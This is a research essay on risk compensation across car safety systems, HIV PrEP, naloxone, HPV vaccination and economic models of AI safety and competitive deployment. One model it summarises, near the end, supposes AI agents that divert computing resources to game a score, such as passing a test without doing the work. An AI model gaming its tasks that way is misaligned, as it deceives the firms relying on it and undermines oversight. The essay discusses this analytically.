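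The evidence that drivers compensate less for features they don't notice is reasonable but indirect. Researchers have mostly compared different devices in different places, and the devices vary in more than how noticeable they are. A stronger test would be to give two groups identical cars and tell only one group about a hidden safety feature.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking detects obstacles ahead with sensors and brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. Because it prevents crashes, it should encourage risk compensation, but it doesn't activate on most trips, so drivers have few chances to get used to it.

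PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) is the largest study of these systems so far. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles from the 2015–2023 model years with police crash reports from 16 states.

| Equipment | Type of crash | Reduction in all such crashes | Reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries |
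|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

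The 49% reduction comes from real-world driving, so it already reflects any tendency to follow more closely or brake later because the car might intervene. If the system would have prevented, say, 60% of these crashes with no change in behaviour, drivers offset less than a fifth of its benefit. The reduction rose from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology. Growing reliance on the system would have lowered the reduction, so improvements in the technology must have outweighed any such effect.

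The method could miss it if drivers became less careful in general. PARTS compared the crashes that a feature should prevent with crashes it shouldn't affect, using the second group to measure how much people drove. Suppose a group of cars would have 100 crashes of each type, and emergency braking halves the first type. If drivers also become careless enough to have 10% more crashes of every type, the cars will have 55 and 110. Because 55 is half of 110, the study would still report a 50% reduction, even though total crashes had fallen from 200 to 165 instead of 150.

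German insurance records show a similar pattern. *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), from UDV, the accident research arm of the German insurers' association, covers serious claims from 2011 to 2022. Collisions with a moving or waiting vehicle ahead made up a quarter of accidents among cars without emergency braking, but only 12.5% among cars with it. If other accidents were equally common in both groups, the rate of these collisions fell by a bit more than half. But the group with emergency braking had only 160 accidents, and the database can't show how many accidents were avoided.

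### Partial automation and attention

Drivers can offset added safety by looking away from the road as well as by driving faster. Winston and colleagues suggested in 2006 that people might respond to collision-avoidance systems by "paying less attention to their driving". The concern is greatest with partial automation, where the car controls its speed and steering but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. Unlike emergency braking, such a system works continuously, so the driver is always aware of it.

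Most of the experiments Vrolix reviews tested adaptive cruise control, a part of partial automation that keeps a set gap behind the vehicle ahead. Rudin-Brown and Parker had 18 people follow another car around a closed track and press the brake when its brake lights came on. With adaptive cruise control, they reacted more slowly and were about a third less likely to respond within a safe time. They also kept to their lane less accurately. These effects were strongest in people who scored high on a measure of thrill-seeking.

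In a simulator study by Stanton and colleagues, the cruise control failed to react to the car ahead, and four of the 12 drivers hit that car. Nilsson found that drivers using cruise control hit a stationary queue more often than drivers without it, even though the researchers had told them about its limits. The drivers using it seem to have expected the car to respond to the queue, which early systems could not detect.

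These experiments show that attention can fall, but not how many crashes result today. The experiments are at least two decades old, and many newer cars can brake automatically for stopped traffic. A driver who looks away more often but has emergency braking may be safer or less safe than an attentive driver without it.

Lane centring, the other main part of partial automation, steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. In the PARTS figures, cars that had it did about as well as cars with only lane keeping, which steers only when the car drifts towards the edge. Lane centring may have had no extra benefit, or drivers may have cancelled it by paying less attention. The figures can't show which, because PARTS knew what features each car had when it left the factory but not whether the driver had switched them on, and it didn't measure attention.

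## HIV prevention pills, naloxone and other health protection

Road safety researchers have seldom been able to assign safer equipment at random, as Aschenbrenner and Biehl did with the Munich taxis. Medical researchers routinely use random assignment to test drugs. But many drug trials also keep participants from knowing whether they have the real drug, and people can't change their behavior in response to protection they don't know they have.

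### What a placebo hides

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, means taking HIV drugs before any contact with the virus to prevent infection. The early trials gave some participants PrEP and others a placebo, an identical pill with no drug in it. If everyone in such a trial thought they had an even chance of having the real pill, and took 10% more sexual risk as a result, comparing the two groups would not reveal the increase.

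*Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) explains that researchers want the drug and placebo groups to behave alike, so that any difference in infections comes from the drug. But a trial like this can't show how people will act once a doctor tells them that the pill is real and works.

*No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* tried to address this problem by comparing 553 participants who believed they were taking PrEP with 223 who believed they were taking the placebo. PrEP had cut HIV infections by 44% in the trial. The first group reported more partners at the start, but the gap did not widen during the trial. This is weak evidence, because another 1,429 participants made no guess. Dunn and Glidden add that nobody knew at the time how well PrEP worked, so even participants who were confident they had the drug had limited reason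 to take more risks.

### The PROUD trial

An open trial, in which everyone knows who has the drug, can reveal risk compensation. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, enrolled 544 men who had recently had anal sex without a condom, at 13 sexual health clinics in England. A computer assigned 275 to start daily PrEP immediately and 269 to start after a year. The difference in HIV infections between the groups over that year therefore reflects the drug's effect, any missed pills and any change in behaviour.

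| Outcome | PrEP at once | PrEP after a year |
|---|---|---|
| New HIV infections | 3 | 20 |
| New HIV infections per 100 people per year | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Reported ten or more receptive partners without a condom in the past 90 days | 21% | 12% |
| Caught gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis | 57% | 50% |
| Average number of screens for these infections | 4.2 | 3.6 |

HIV infections fell by 86%, and in October 2014 the trial's steering committee recommended offering PrEP to everyone still waiting. Three men in the first group caught HIV. One had probably caught it before he started the pills, and the other two seem to have stopped taking them.

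On these figures, changed behaviour cancelled at most about 14% of PrEP's benefit, because PrEP could not have prevented more than 100% of infections. If HIV fell by only 64%, the low end of the trial's margin of error, the maximum is 36%. The true offset was probably well below either figure, because missed pills explain at least some of the infections that PrEP didn't prevent.

Yet some men seem to have taken more risk. The share who had receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners was nine percentage points higher in the group on PrEP, although the total number of partners did not clearly differ. There is much less evidence on behaviour than on HIV. Too few participants filled in their monthly questionnaires and diaries for the researchers to use them, and only 406 returned the questionnaire at one year.

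HIV infections can fall sharply among people who take PrEP even if they have riskier sex. According to a modelling study that the iPrEx researchers cite, taking PrEP daily reduces the risk of HIV by 96–99%. Suppose 100 men would have nine HIV infections and 60 other sexually transmitted infections a year without PrEP. If they all take it and then have 50% more risky sex, a 96% reduction leaves about 0.5 HIV infections a year, so the extra sex offsets only 2% of PrEP's benefit against HIV. They would need to have 25 times as much risky sex to return to nine HIV infections a year. But PrEP does not protect against gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis, so the other infections rise from 60 to 90.

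### Did other infections rise?

In PROUD, more men on PrEP had a bacterial infection, but they also visited the clinic more often to collect their pills and had more tests. Many of these infections cause no symptoms, so more testing finds more of them. After McCormack and colleagues adjusted for the number of screens, the odds of having an infection were 7% higher in the PrEP group, with a margin of error from 22% lower to 46% higher. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate rise.

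Later studies of PrEP in ordinary use are larger but have no randomly assigned comparison group. Ong, Baggaley and colleagues (2019), in *Global Epidemiologic Characteristics of Sexually Transmitted Infections Among Individuals Using Preexposure Prophylaxis*, pooled 88 studies and found that 23.9% of people starting PrEP already had chlamydia, gonorrhoea or early syphilis. A high infection rate among users therefore does not show that PrEP caused it.

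Comparing the same people before and after they start PrEP partly solves this problem. *Questioning risk compensation* made this comparison for 1,326 users in the Danish capital region between 2019 and 2022. Diagnoses rose from 35 to 81 per 100 people per year. But testing rose even faster, from roughly four to ten tests per person per year, and the share of positive tests fell slightly, from 8.9% to 7.8%. Adjusted for testing, diagnoses rose by 35%. Some of that increase may reflect timing, because people may ask for PrEP just as their sex lives become riskier.

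*HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, a study of young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles, screened everyone every six months whether or not they took PrEP. This avoided most of the bias that arises when people on PrEP are tested more often. While on PrEP, the men reported sex without a condom with about 2.5 more partners per six months, but they had no more gonorrhoea or chlamydia than when they were off it. They also went for extra tests while on PrEP, so doctors may have treated infections before they spread.

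Other results suggest a rise. *Tenofovir to Prevent HIV Infection in Western China* found somewhat riskier behaviour among people taking the drug, and cites a review of 17 open studies in which bacterial infections increased among users. The question is still disputed, and *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections*, a 2026 study of African women, notes that these infections were already increasing before PrEP existed. A moderate rise among users in some places seems likely, though much smaller than the raw diagnoses suggest. Doctors can cure the bacterial infections, but HIV needs lifelong treatment, so total harm among users has almost certainly fallen.

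Risk compensation may also grow as people learn how well PrEP works. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, observe that it is more evident in recent studies, which fits this explanation. They ran a randomised trial among female sex workers in Dakar, Senegal, who have a strong reason to compensate because clients pay more for sex without a condom. The women referred for PrEP were still 11 percentage points more likely to report using condoms with all of their last three clients. This result is weak evidence because the analysis covers only 308 of the 500 women in the trial, and those on PrEP may have overstated their condom use.

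The PROUD trial also excluded men who always used condoms. These men could change the most, by giving up condoms once they have PrEP. Dunn and Glidden warn that researchers will find it hard to detect this switch.

### Naloxone and overdose deaths

Naloxone blocks the effects of opioids such as heroin and can restore an overdose victim's breathing within minutes if a bystander gives it in time. Americans once needed a personal prescription to get it. By mid-2017, every state had made access easier, for example by letting pharmacies supply it to anyone who asked.

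In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) asked whether easier access to naloxone had encouraged riskier drug use. States changed their naloxone laws at different times, so the economists compared how outcomes changed in cities where a law had taken effect with how they changed in cities where one had not yet done so. They adjusted for other opioid laws and each state's existing trend. Their data ended in 2015.

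After the laws, opioid-related emergency room visits rose by 15% and opioid-related theft by 30%. Deaths did not change on average but rose by 14% in the Midwest. Doleac and Mukherjee called this moral hazard, but people who take a larger dose because naloxone is nearby are risking their own lives, which makes it risk compensation. Doleac and Mukherjee also acknowledged that the increases could occur without any change in behaviour, because people saved by naloxone may go on using drugs, overdosing and stealing as before. They could not separate the two effects.

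A finding that deaths did not fall is also ambiguous. Suppose a city has 1,000 overdoses a year, 100 of them fatal. If naloxone cuts the death rate per overdose from 10% to 8%, deaths fall to 80 unless people overdose more often. A rise to 1,250 overdoses would bring deaths back to 100, fully offsetting the benefit. But deaths would also stay at 100 if the law put hardly any naloxone into people's hands.

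Baltimore's health commissioner, Leana Wen, raised this second possibility when the study appeared. She said it wrongly assumed that passing a law gave everyone easy access at once, as quoted in Baltimore City Health Department's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018). Doleac and Mukherjee had noted that slow access would push their estimates towards zero. Slow access would therefore not explain the rise in emergency visits, but it makes the lack of change in deaths much less informative.

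Later evidence supports Wen's objection. In *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024) counted how much naloxone pharmacies supplied. Before 2016, most of it came as an injection that bystanders needed training to give. Laws that let pharmacies supply it directly added only about 1.4 packages per 100,000 residents each quarter and had no significant average effect on deaths. An easy-to-use nasal spray, Narcan, went on sale in February 2016, and the increase in states that already had such laws was then about 9 per 100,000. These counts exclude kits that public programmes hand out. In Baltimore, the city health commissioner's programme went from 42 kits a month to 769 after Maryland's law.

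Once naloxone spray was available, deaths from opioids other than fentanyl and similar synthetic drugs began to fall. States that passed laws after the spray arrived had about 0.6 fewer of these deaths per 100,000 people each quarter. Deaths involving synthetic opioids did not fall, perhaps because these stronger drugs often require several doses of naloxone. Fentanyl was spreading through the drug supply in the same years, so part of the decline in other opioid deaths could be due to a change in which drugs people were taking.

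### The dispute over the data

Emergency visits are an imperfect measure of drug use. Critics of the 2018 study told the health writer Jan Greene that people given naloxone are supposed to go to hospital afterwards, and that emergency room use was rising anyway as the public insurance programme Medicaid expanded. Doleac and Mukherjee reanalysed parts of their work and stood by their conclusions. Their published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), reports the same pattern in milder terms, with "no net measurable reduction" in deaths.

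Alexeev (2026) raises more serious problems in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*. He could not verify the origin of the internet search data that Doleac and Mukherjee used to measure interest in naloxone, and he found wrong dates for some laws and invalid statistical tests. After correcting these problems, he found that the laws did not increase opioid emergency admissions. Filter, an outlet sympathetic to wider naloxone access, reports in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* that 15 states had hospital data missing for some quarters and that figures for ten states did not match the original study.

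Alexeev's work removes most of the support for the claim that the laws led to riskier drug use, but it does not prove that access to naloxone has no effect on how people use drugs. If the early laws supplied as little naloxone as Peet and colleagues found, drug users gained little new protection, and we would expect no change in admissions whether or not naloxone encourages risk-taking.

Estimates of the laws' effect on deaths also conflict. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2017), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, linked the laws to 9–11% fewer opioid deaths and found no increase in the recreational use of painkillers. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found more deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine after the laws. Naloxone has no effect on cocaine, so the increase in cocaine deaths suggests that something else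 was also changing. *When effects cannot be estimated* (2021) offers one reason for the conflict. States often passed naloxone laws together with related ones, and no statistical method can reliably separate the effects of two laws that are nearly always passed together.

There is little doubt that naloxone works in a single overdose. Fischer, Asher and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, found that 98.3% of overdose victims survived when programmes had given naloxone to people who use drugs. That figure measures risk per use, but it doesn't show how many victims would have survived anyway or whether the number of overdoses changed.

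Naloxone is also unpleasant enough to discourage people from relying on it. *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* reports a small set of interviews in which people revived with naloxone described severe withdrawal. One called it the worst pain he had ever felt. Everyone interviewed denied taking more risk because naloxone was available, though some thought other people might.

*Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, a 2024 study that supports wider access, describes the earlier literature as refuting moral hazard. This overstates the evidence, because deaths can fall even if riskier drug use cancels part of naloxone's benefit. The best current reading is that naloxone saves lives when people can easily get and use it, and that nobody has measured the size of any such offset well.

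### HPV vaccination and sexual behaviour

Human papillomavirus, or HPV, spreads through sex and can cause several cancers. Vaccination works best before people become sexually active, and some parents feared that it would encourage their children to have sex. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, examined this concern in a 2025 review by looking at rates of other sexually transmitted infections. The review, *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes*, concluded with moderate certainty that vaccination probably does not increase sexual activity.

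Some of the studies behind that conclusion are imprecise. One compared 493 girls who got the vaccine at age 11 or 12 with 905 who did not. The vaccinated girls had 32% less chlamydia, but the margin of error ran from 94% less to nearly eight times as much.

*Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* surveyed girls aged 16 and 17 over two years, starting with 2,989. Vaccinated girls were slightly more likely to be sexually active and less likely to use condoms with a steady partner, but they had slightly fewer lifetime partners. They were also more likely to live in cities and drink alcohol, differences that the vaccine can't explain. In the United States, *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut* (Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues, 2019) found no sign of either change among college-age men and women.

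The vaccine may give teenagers little reason to change their behavior, because it protects them mainly against cancers that would appear years later and does not change the risks of pregnancy or other infections.

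## Models and an experiment on safer AI and riskier deployment

Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and nobody can randomly assign better safeguards to half of them, as in a drug trial. The concern that safer AI leads to riskier deployment therefore rests mostly on mathematical models. Researchers can use these models to work out when developers' response to better safety would leave people in more danger than before, but not to measure how strongly real developers respond.

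### One developer

The economist Philip Trammell analysed the simplest case, a single developer with no rivals. People outside the company first do some amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses how much capability to deploy, C, which covers both how powerful its AI system is and how widely people use it. The system either works safely or causes a catastrophe that wipes everyone out. Trammell assumes that

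chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

where e is a constant, about 2.72. If the developer deploys nothing, survival is certain. Each added unit of capability cuts the chance of survival by some proportion, which is smaller when people have done more safety work.

The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the value of a world without the system. Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the developer, so one more unit of C always adds one unit of value. The developer wants to maximise

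expected utility = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability raises the value of surviving at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving at a rate of 1/S. It pays to add capability until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. The best choice is therefore

C = S − k

or zero if S is less than k, because then even the first bit of capability costs more in danger than it adds in value. With the best choice put back into the first equation, the chance of survival is e^(k/S − 1). When k is positive and S is above it, that chance falls as safety work increases.

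The table gives the results for k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work, S | Capability deployed, C | Chance of survival | Developer's expected utility | Chance of survival if C can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.07 | 0.74 |

Suppose safety work rises from 2 to 4. If the developer kept C at 1, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 39% to 22%. Instead, the developer raises C to 3, so the chance rises to 53%, an offset of about 178%.

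This happens because doubling the safety work halves the proportional drop in the chance of survival from each added unit of capability, so the developer wants to double C + k. Since k is fixed, C has to more than double, and capability grows faster than safety. If k were zero, C would exactly double and the chance of survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work people did, which is a full offset. The offset would be partial only if the developer thought a world without its system was worse than the catastrophe.

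The developer's expected utility rises at every step, because it judges the extra capability to be worth the extra danger, so it is not making a mistake. Other people may disagree, since they face the same catastrophe but may get much less of the benefit. The safety work can leave them worse off. Someone who also values a world without the system at 1, but receives only a tenth of the value of the added capability, has an expected utility of 1 when S is 1 and between 0.61 and 0.77 when S is 2, 4 or 10.

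The exact figures depend on the survival equation. If the chance of catastrophe is C²/S instead, a developer with k = 1 still takes more risk as safety work increases, but the chance of survival falls only from 0.89 when S is 1 to 0.77 when S is 10.

### When safety work backfires

Trammell's model has no upper limit on how much a developer can gain by deploying more. In reality, the gain is limited at any given time, because development costs money and even a perfectly safe system can be only so useful. Once the developer has reached the limit, it can't respond to further safety work by deploying more, so all of that work reduces the danger. The last column of the table shows the effect of such a limit. Survival falls until S reaches 4 and then recovers, to 0.74 when S is 10 and 0.86 when S is 20.

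Safety work is therefore likely to backfire when two conditions hold. The first, which nearly everyone would accept, is that life without the system is better than the catastrophe. The second is that fear of accidents is keeping deployment well below the level the developer would choose if nothing could go wrong.

Trammell gives the example of aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Making aircraft safe enough to use therefore increased the number of accidents. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer. Airlines had little to gain from offsetting this with reckless flying, which would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

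In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) discuss risk compensation as one reason that AI alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, could be counterproductive. They call this the "dangerous valley" problem. The name fits the capped version of Trammell's model, in which a moderate amount of safety work leaves people worse off than either very little or a great deal.

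The effect of safety research also depends on which system it makes safer. Suppose a developer can release a modest system worth 4 with a 90% chance of survival, or a powerful one worth 8 with a 40% chance. The modest system has the higher expected value, 3.6 compared with 3.2, so the developer releases it. If research raises the modest system's chance to 95%, everyone is safer. If it instead raises the powerful system's chance to 60%, that system's expected value rises to 4.8, so the developer releases it and the chance of survival falls from 90% to 60%. Trammell concludes that, as far as risk compensation is concerned, it is better to work on the system a developer was going to release anyway. He notes that there can be other reasons to work on the powerful one, for example that fewer people are already working on it.

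A developer that overestimates what safety work achieves will add too much capability in response. Peltzman's drivers could learn from ordinary crashes how well their cars protected them, but a developer can't learn from a catastrophe that no one survives.

### Doubts about restraint

Critics of the model have questioned whether the second condition holds. If developers are already releasing systems as fast as they can, safety concerns are not holding them back, so better safety can't speed them up. The developer in the table would then be at its limit of 3, where every bit of safety work helps. Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint when he wrote, but expected more once AI systems could bring enormous benefits along with serious danger. The most advanced systems were much weaker then, so whether developers now hold back has to be judged from their release decisions.

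This objection implies that safety research is most clearly useful to a reckless developer, because a careful one has more restraint to give up. But the careful developer may still be safer. With S at 4 and a limit of 10 on capability, a developer that ignored danger would deploy 10 units and leave an 8% chance of survival, compared with 47% for the developer that weighs the risk. Extra safety work raises the reckless developer's chance more because that chance starts so low.

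Another objection is that much of what people call safety work, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, shows developers and governments how dangerous a system is but doesn't itself make the system safer. In the model, this work corrects the developer's estimate of S but doesn't raise S. Suppose S is 4 but the developer thinks it is 8. The developer deploys 7 units of capability, and the real chance of survival is 17%. If a test reveals the mistake, the developer cuts back to 3 units and the chance rises to 47%.

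Information also helps when several developers disagree about the danger. The developer with the lowest estimate is likely to go ahead first, and its estimate is probably too low. Evidence that brings the estimates closer together makes this less likely. However, accurate information can also increase deployment. If a developer is holding back because it overestimates the danger of a system, a test that corrects the estimate removes that reason for restraint.

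Trammell expects the offset to be only partial in most cases, because the second condition often fails and developers take time to respond. Until they do, the danger is lower. The lag also makes the response hard to see, so a safety researcher who notices no change in deployment a month after publishing a paper has learned little about the paper's long-run effect.

### Adding competitors

A developer with rivals has another reason to respond to added safety by taking more risk, as the racing drivers did in the earlier example. In the main model of this problem for AI, the safety-performance tradeoff model of Trager, Bova and colleagues, each company chooses between a safer system and one that performs better and is more likely to win the race. Their *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022) lets users set the conditions of the race and see how safe the winning system is.

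A simple invented contest shows how competition can cancel a safety improvement. Two identical developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability, and only the winner deploys its system. The chance of survival is the same as in Trammell's model. A developer gets nothing if it loses or if there is a catastrophe.

A single developer would have no reason to take any risk, because the smallest possible amount of capability would win it the prize. With two developers, one that raises its capability by 1% raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.25%, a proportional gain of half a percent. The same step lowers its chance of survival by C/S percent. The gain and the loss balance when C is half of S. The chance of survival is then e^(−1/2), or 61%, no matter how much safety work anyone does, because each rival turns all the added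 safety into capability. Neither becomes more likely to win. With three developers, the same reasoning gives a 51% chance of survival.

If capability can't exceed 3, the chance of survival stays at 61% only until S reaches 6. Further safety work then raises it, to 74% when S is 10. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, describes this pattern in the full model. It calls the limit a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is too expensive to be worthwhile. Small safety breakthroughs may achieve nothing while companies are below the boundary, but a large enough one will take them to it. A breakthrough that also leads researchers to new technologies could move the boundary outward, which would cancel some of its benefit.

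In the tradeoff model, competition can also lead developers to more than cancel out a safety improvement, but Modeling Cooperation considers this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It requires a particular formula for who wins, and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Safety work has this property in Trammell's survival equation, where S protects a hugely capable system in the same proportion as a modest one. Much of the disagreement about whether AI safety could backfire therefore depends on whether methods that work on today's systems will keep working on more powerful ones. If they won't, and a developer knows this, they give it less reason to deploy the more powerful systems.

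In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when rival states, rather than companies, will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds off unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the lagging state is close behind, it gambles on getting ahead by cutting corners, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues also find that when rivals are not deploying the riskiest technologies, the benefit of making those technologies safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". Trammell's second condition applies to this race too, because states that are holding back can start deploying.

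How strongly rivals respond depends on how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) call this decisiveness in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52.5% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and an 88% chance when it is 20. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting back on safety improves a state's chance of winning by more. Two states that learn their abilities are far apart compete less, while two that learn they are close may drop most of their safety measures to win. Openness about abilities lowers the risk on balance unless the race is highly decisive.

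### More resources

Governments and investors can also try to make AI safer by giving developers more to spend. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. Developers in the model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. More spending on safety makes a disaster less likely, but better performance can make a system harder to keep safe.

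They find that cheaper computing power makes identical rivals less safe when safety can't keep up with performance. Suppose safety and performance both rise with the square root of the computing power used for them, and a developer uses four times as much for each. Performance doubles. The extra computing power for safety would, by itself, double the odds of avoiding disaster. But if those odds also fall with the square of performance, doubling performance divides them by four. The combined effect is to halve the odds, for example from 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) to 2 to 1 (67%). If performance makes safety only slightly harder to achieve, the same increase in computing power improves the odds.

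A small subsidy to just one developer may increase the danger, but a very large one puts that developer so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, and it can spend freely on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as low as one likes. Subsidising the more careful developer usually helps if it is much more careful than its rivals, but often does harm if it is only somewhat more careful, perhaps because the subsidy then brings it and its rivals closer together. These results come from a computer search for each developer's best strategy, and nobody has estimated the model's parameters for real companies well enough to say how large a subsidy would have to be to reduce the danger.

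*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety, here as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Splitting the same total resources among more companies raises both the speed of the race and the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Giving every company more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the number of companies is above or below that critical number.

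Even where added safety doesn't backfire, it may do much less than slowing down would. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. With 5% of their computing power going to safety research, the racing companies get through this period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Making every company spend 25% on safety lowers that chance to 53.6%. A common limit on the computing power they spend on improving AI lowers it to 4.1% and extends the period to 69 months.

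The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so these figures are more useful for comparing two policies under the same assumptions than as forecasts. Gan applies this comparison to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but leaves them free to develop AI as fast as they like. In the model, the audits can reduce the danger, but each company still gains as much from speeding up.

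Using up all of the added safety can be harmless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh suppose that there is a safe level of AI capability, which rises steadily over time. Danger comes only from exceeding it, so two firms that stay exactly at that level run no risk. If safety research made the level rise faster, these firms would develop AI correspondingly faster and still be in no danger. But it is hard to keep both firms there. According to Gan's summary, the firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and staying at the safe level is harder to sustain when they can hide what their systems can do. This suggests that safety work could backfire if it makes exceeding the safe level less frightening but not harmless, because two firms that would have kept to a safe pace may then start to race.

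### Safer products and their markets

Two economic models from 2026 describe how markets could cancel part of a safety improvement without anyone seeking out danger. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. One company provides the underlying AI model to several competing firms, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training.

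Safety training lowers a firm's costs by reducing accidents that damage its reputation or lead to fines. With lower costs, the firm sells more and uses the AI more, and each use could cause an accident. Whether total harm rises depends on how much of the harm per use the training can remove. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year and each does customers an average of 10 cents of harm, or $100,000 in total. Training halves the part of that harm it can affect, and use then grows by 10%.

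| Part of the 10 cents that training can affect | Harm per conversation after training | Total harm with 1.1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cents | 5.5 cents | $60,500 |
| 1 cent | 9.5 cents | $104,500 |

In the second case, the offset is 190%, because training was expected to reduce harm by $5,000, but harm rose by $4,500 instead. Tsoy finds that counting the harm to customers can therefore sometimes lower the best level of spending on safety. As with the invented households by the river, the benefits of the extra use may still outweigh the added harm. The analysis excludes catastrophes, where one accident could outweigh the value of every other use.

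Tsoy's model also includes an offset that Trammell deliberately left out: when the AI provider does more safety training, the firms do less of their own. Suppose the firms want the equivalent of 10,000 training examples in total. If the provider supplies the equivalent of 4,000, they add only 6,000, and the total is no higher than before. The provider makes the product safer only if it supplies more than 10,000. This effect, which economists call crowding out, can cancel the benefit of a safety measure even if nobody deploys a more powerful system or uses one more often.

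Competition has a better effect on safety in Tsoy's model than in the race models. Its firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits, because safer AI lowers a firm's costs and helps it take customers from the others. The results differ because these firms bear much of the cost of their own mistakes, whereas a company that wins a race to a dangerous technology bears only part of the loss if it goes wrong. Stronger competition can still reduce total safety spending by leaving the firms with less profit.

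In the other model, wages cause the offset. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, supposes in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) that firms hand computing power to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent pursues both the firm's profit and a score that the firm doesn't value, such as passing a test without doing the work the test is meant to check, so it diverts some of the computing power. The more computing power agents across the economy divert, the greater the chance of an accident that destroys part of everyone's output.

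Firms can pay for verification, which makes diversion less attractive to their agents, so at first the agents do more useful work. Human workers are more productive alongside useful AI, so firms want to hire more of them, but the number of workers is fixed and wages rise instead. Higher wages reduce the profit from each additional unit of useful AI work, and the agents divert somewhat more again. For example, if verification would have cut diversion from 20% of computing power to 10% at the old wages, but higher wages bring it back up to 12%, the wage increase offsets 20% of the reduction.

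A single firm that verifies more is too small to change wages, so a trial at one firm would miss this offset. Gabor Pinter finds that people are not necessarily better off if all firms spend more on verification, since verification is also costly. But they can be better off if all firms move a little of their spending from computing power to verification, which lowers the risk without reducing useful production. The offset depends on the assumption that an AI agent responds to its firm's profits. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, so his numerical results are a weak guide to the size of the effect.

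### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a simplified race and varied how dangerous unsafe development was. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

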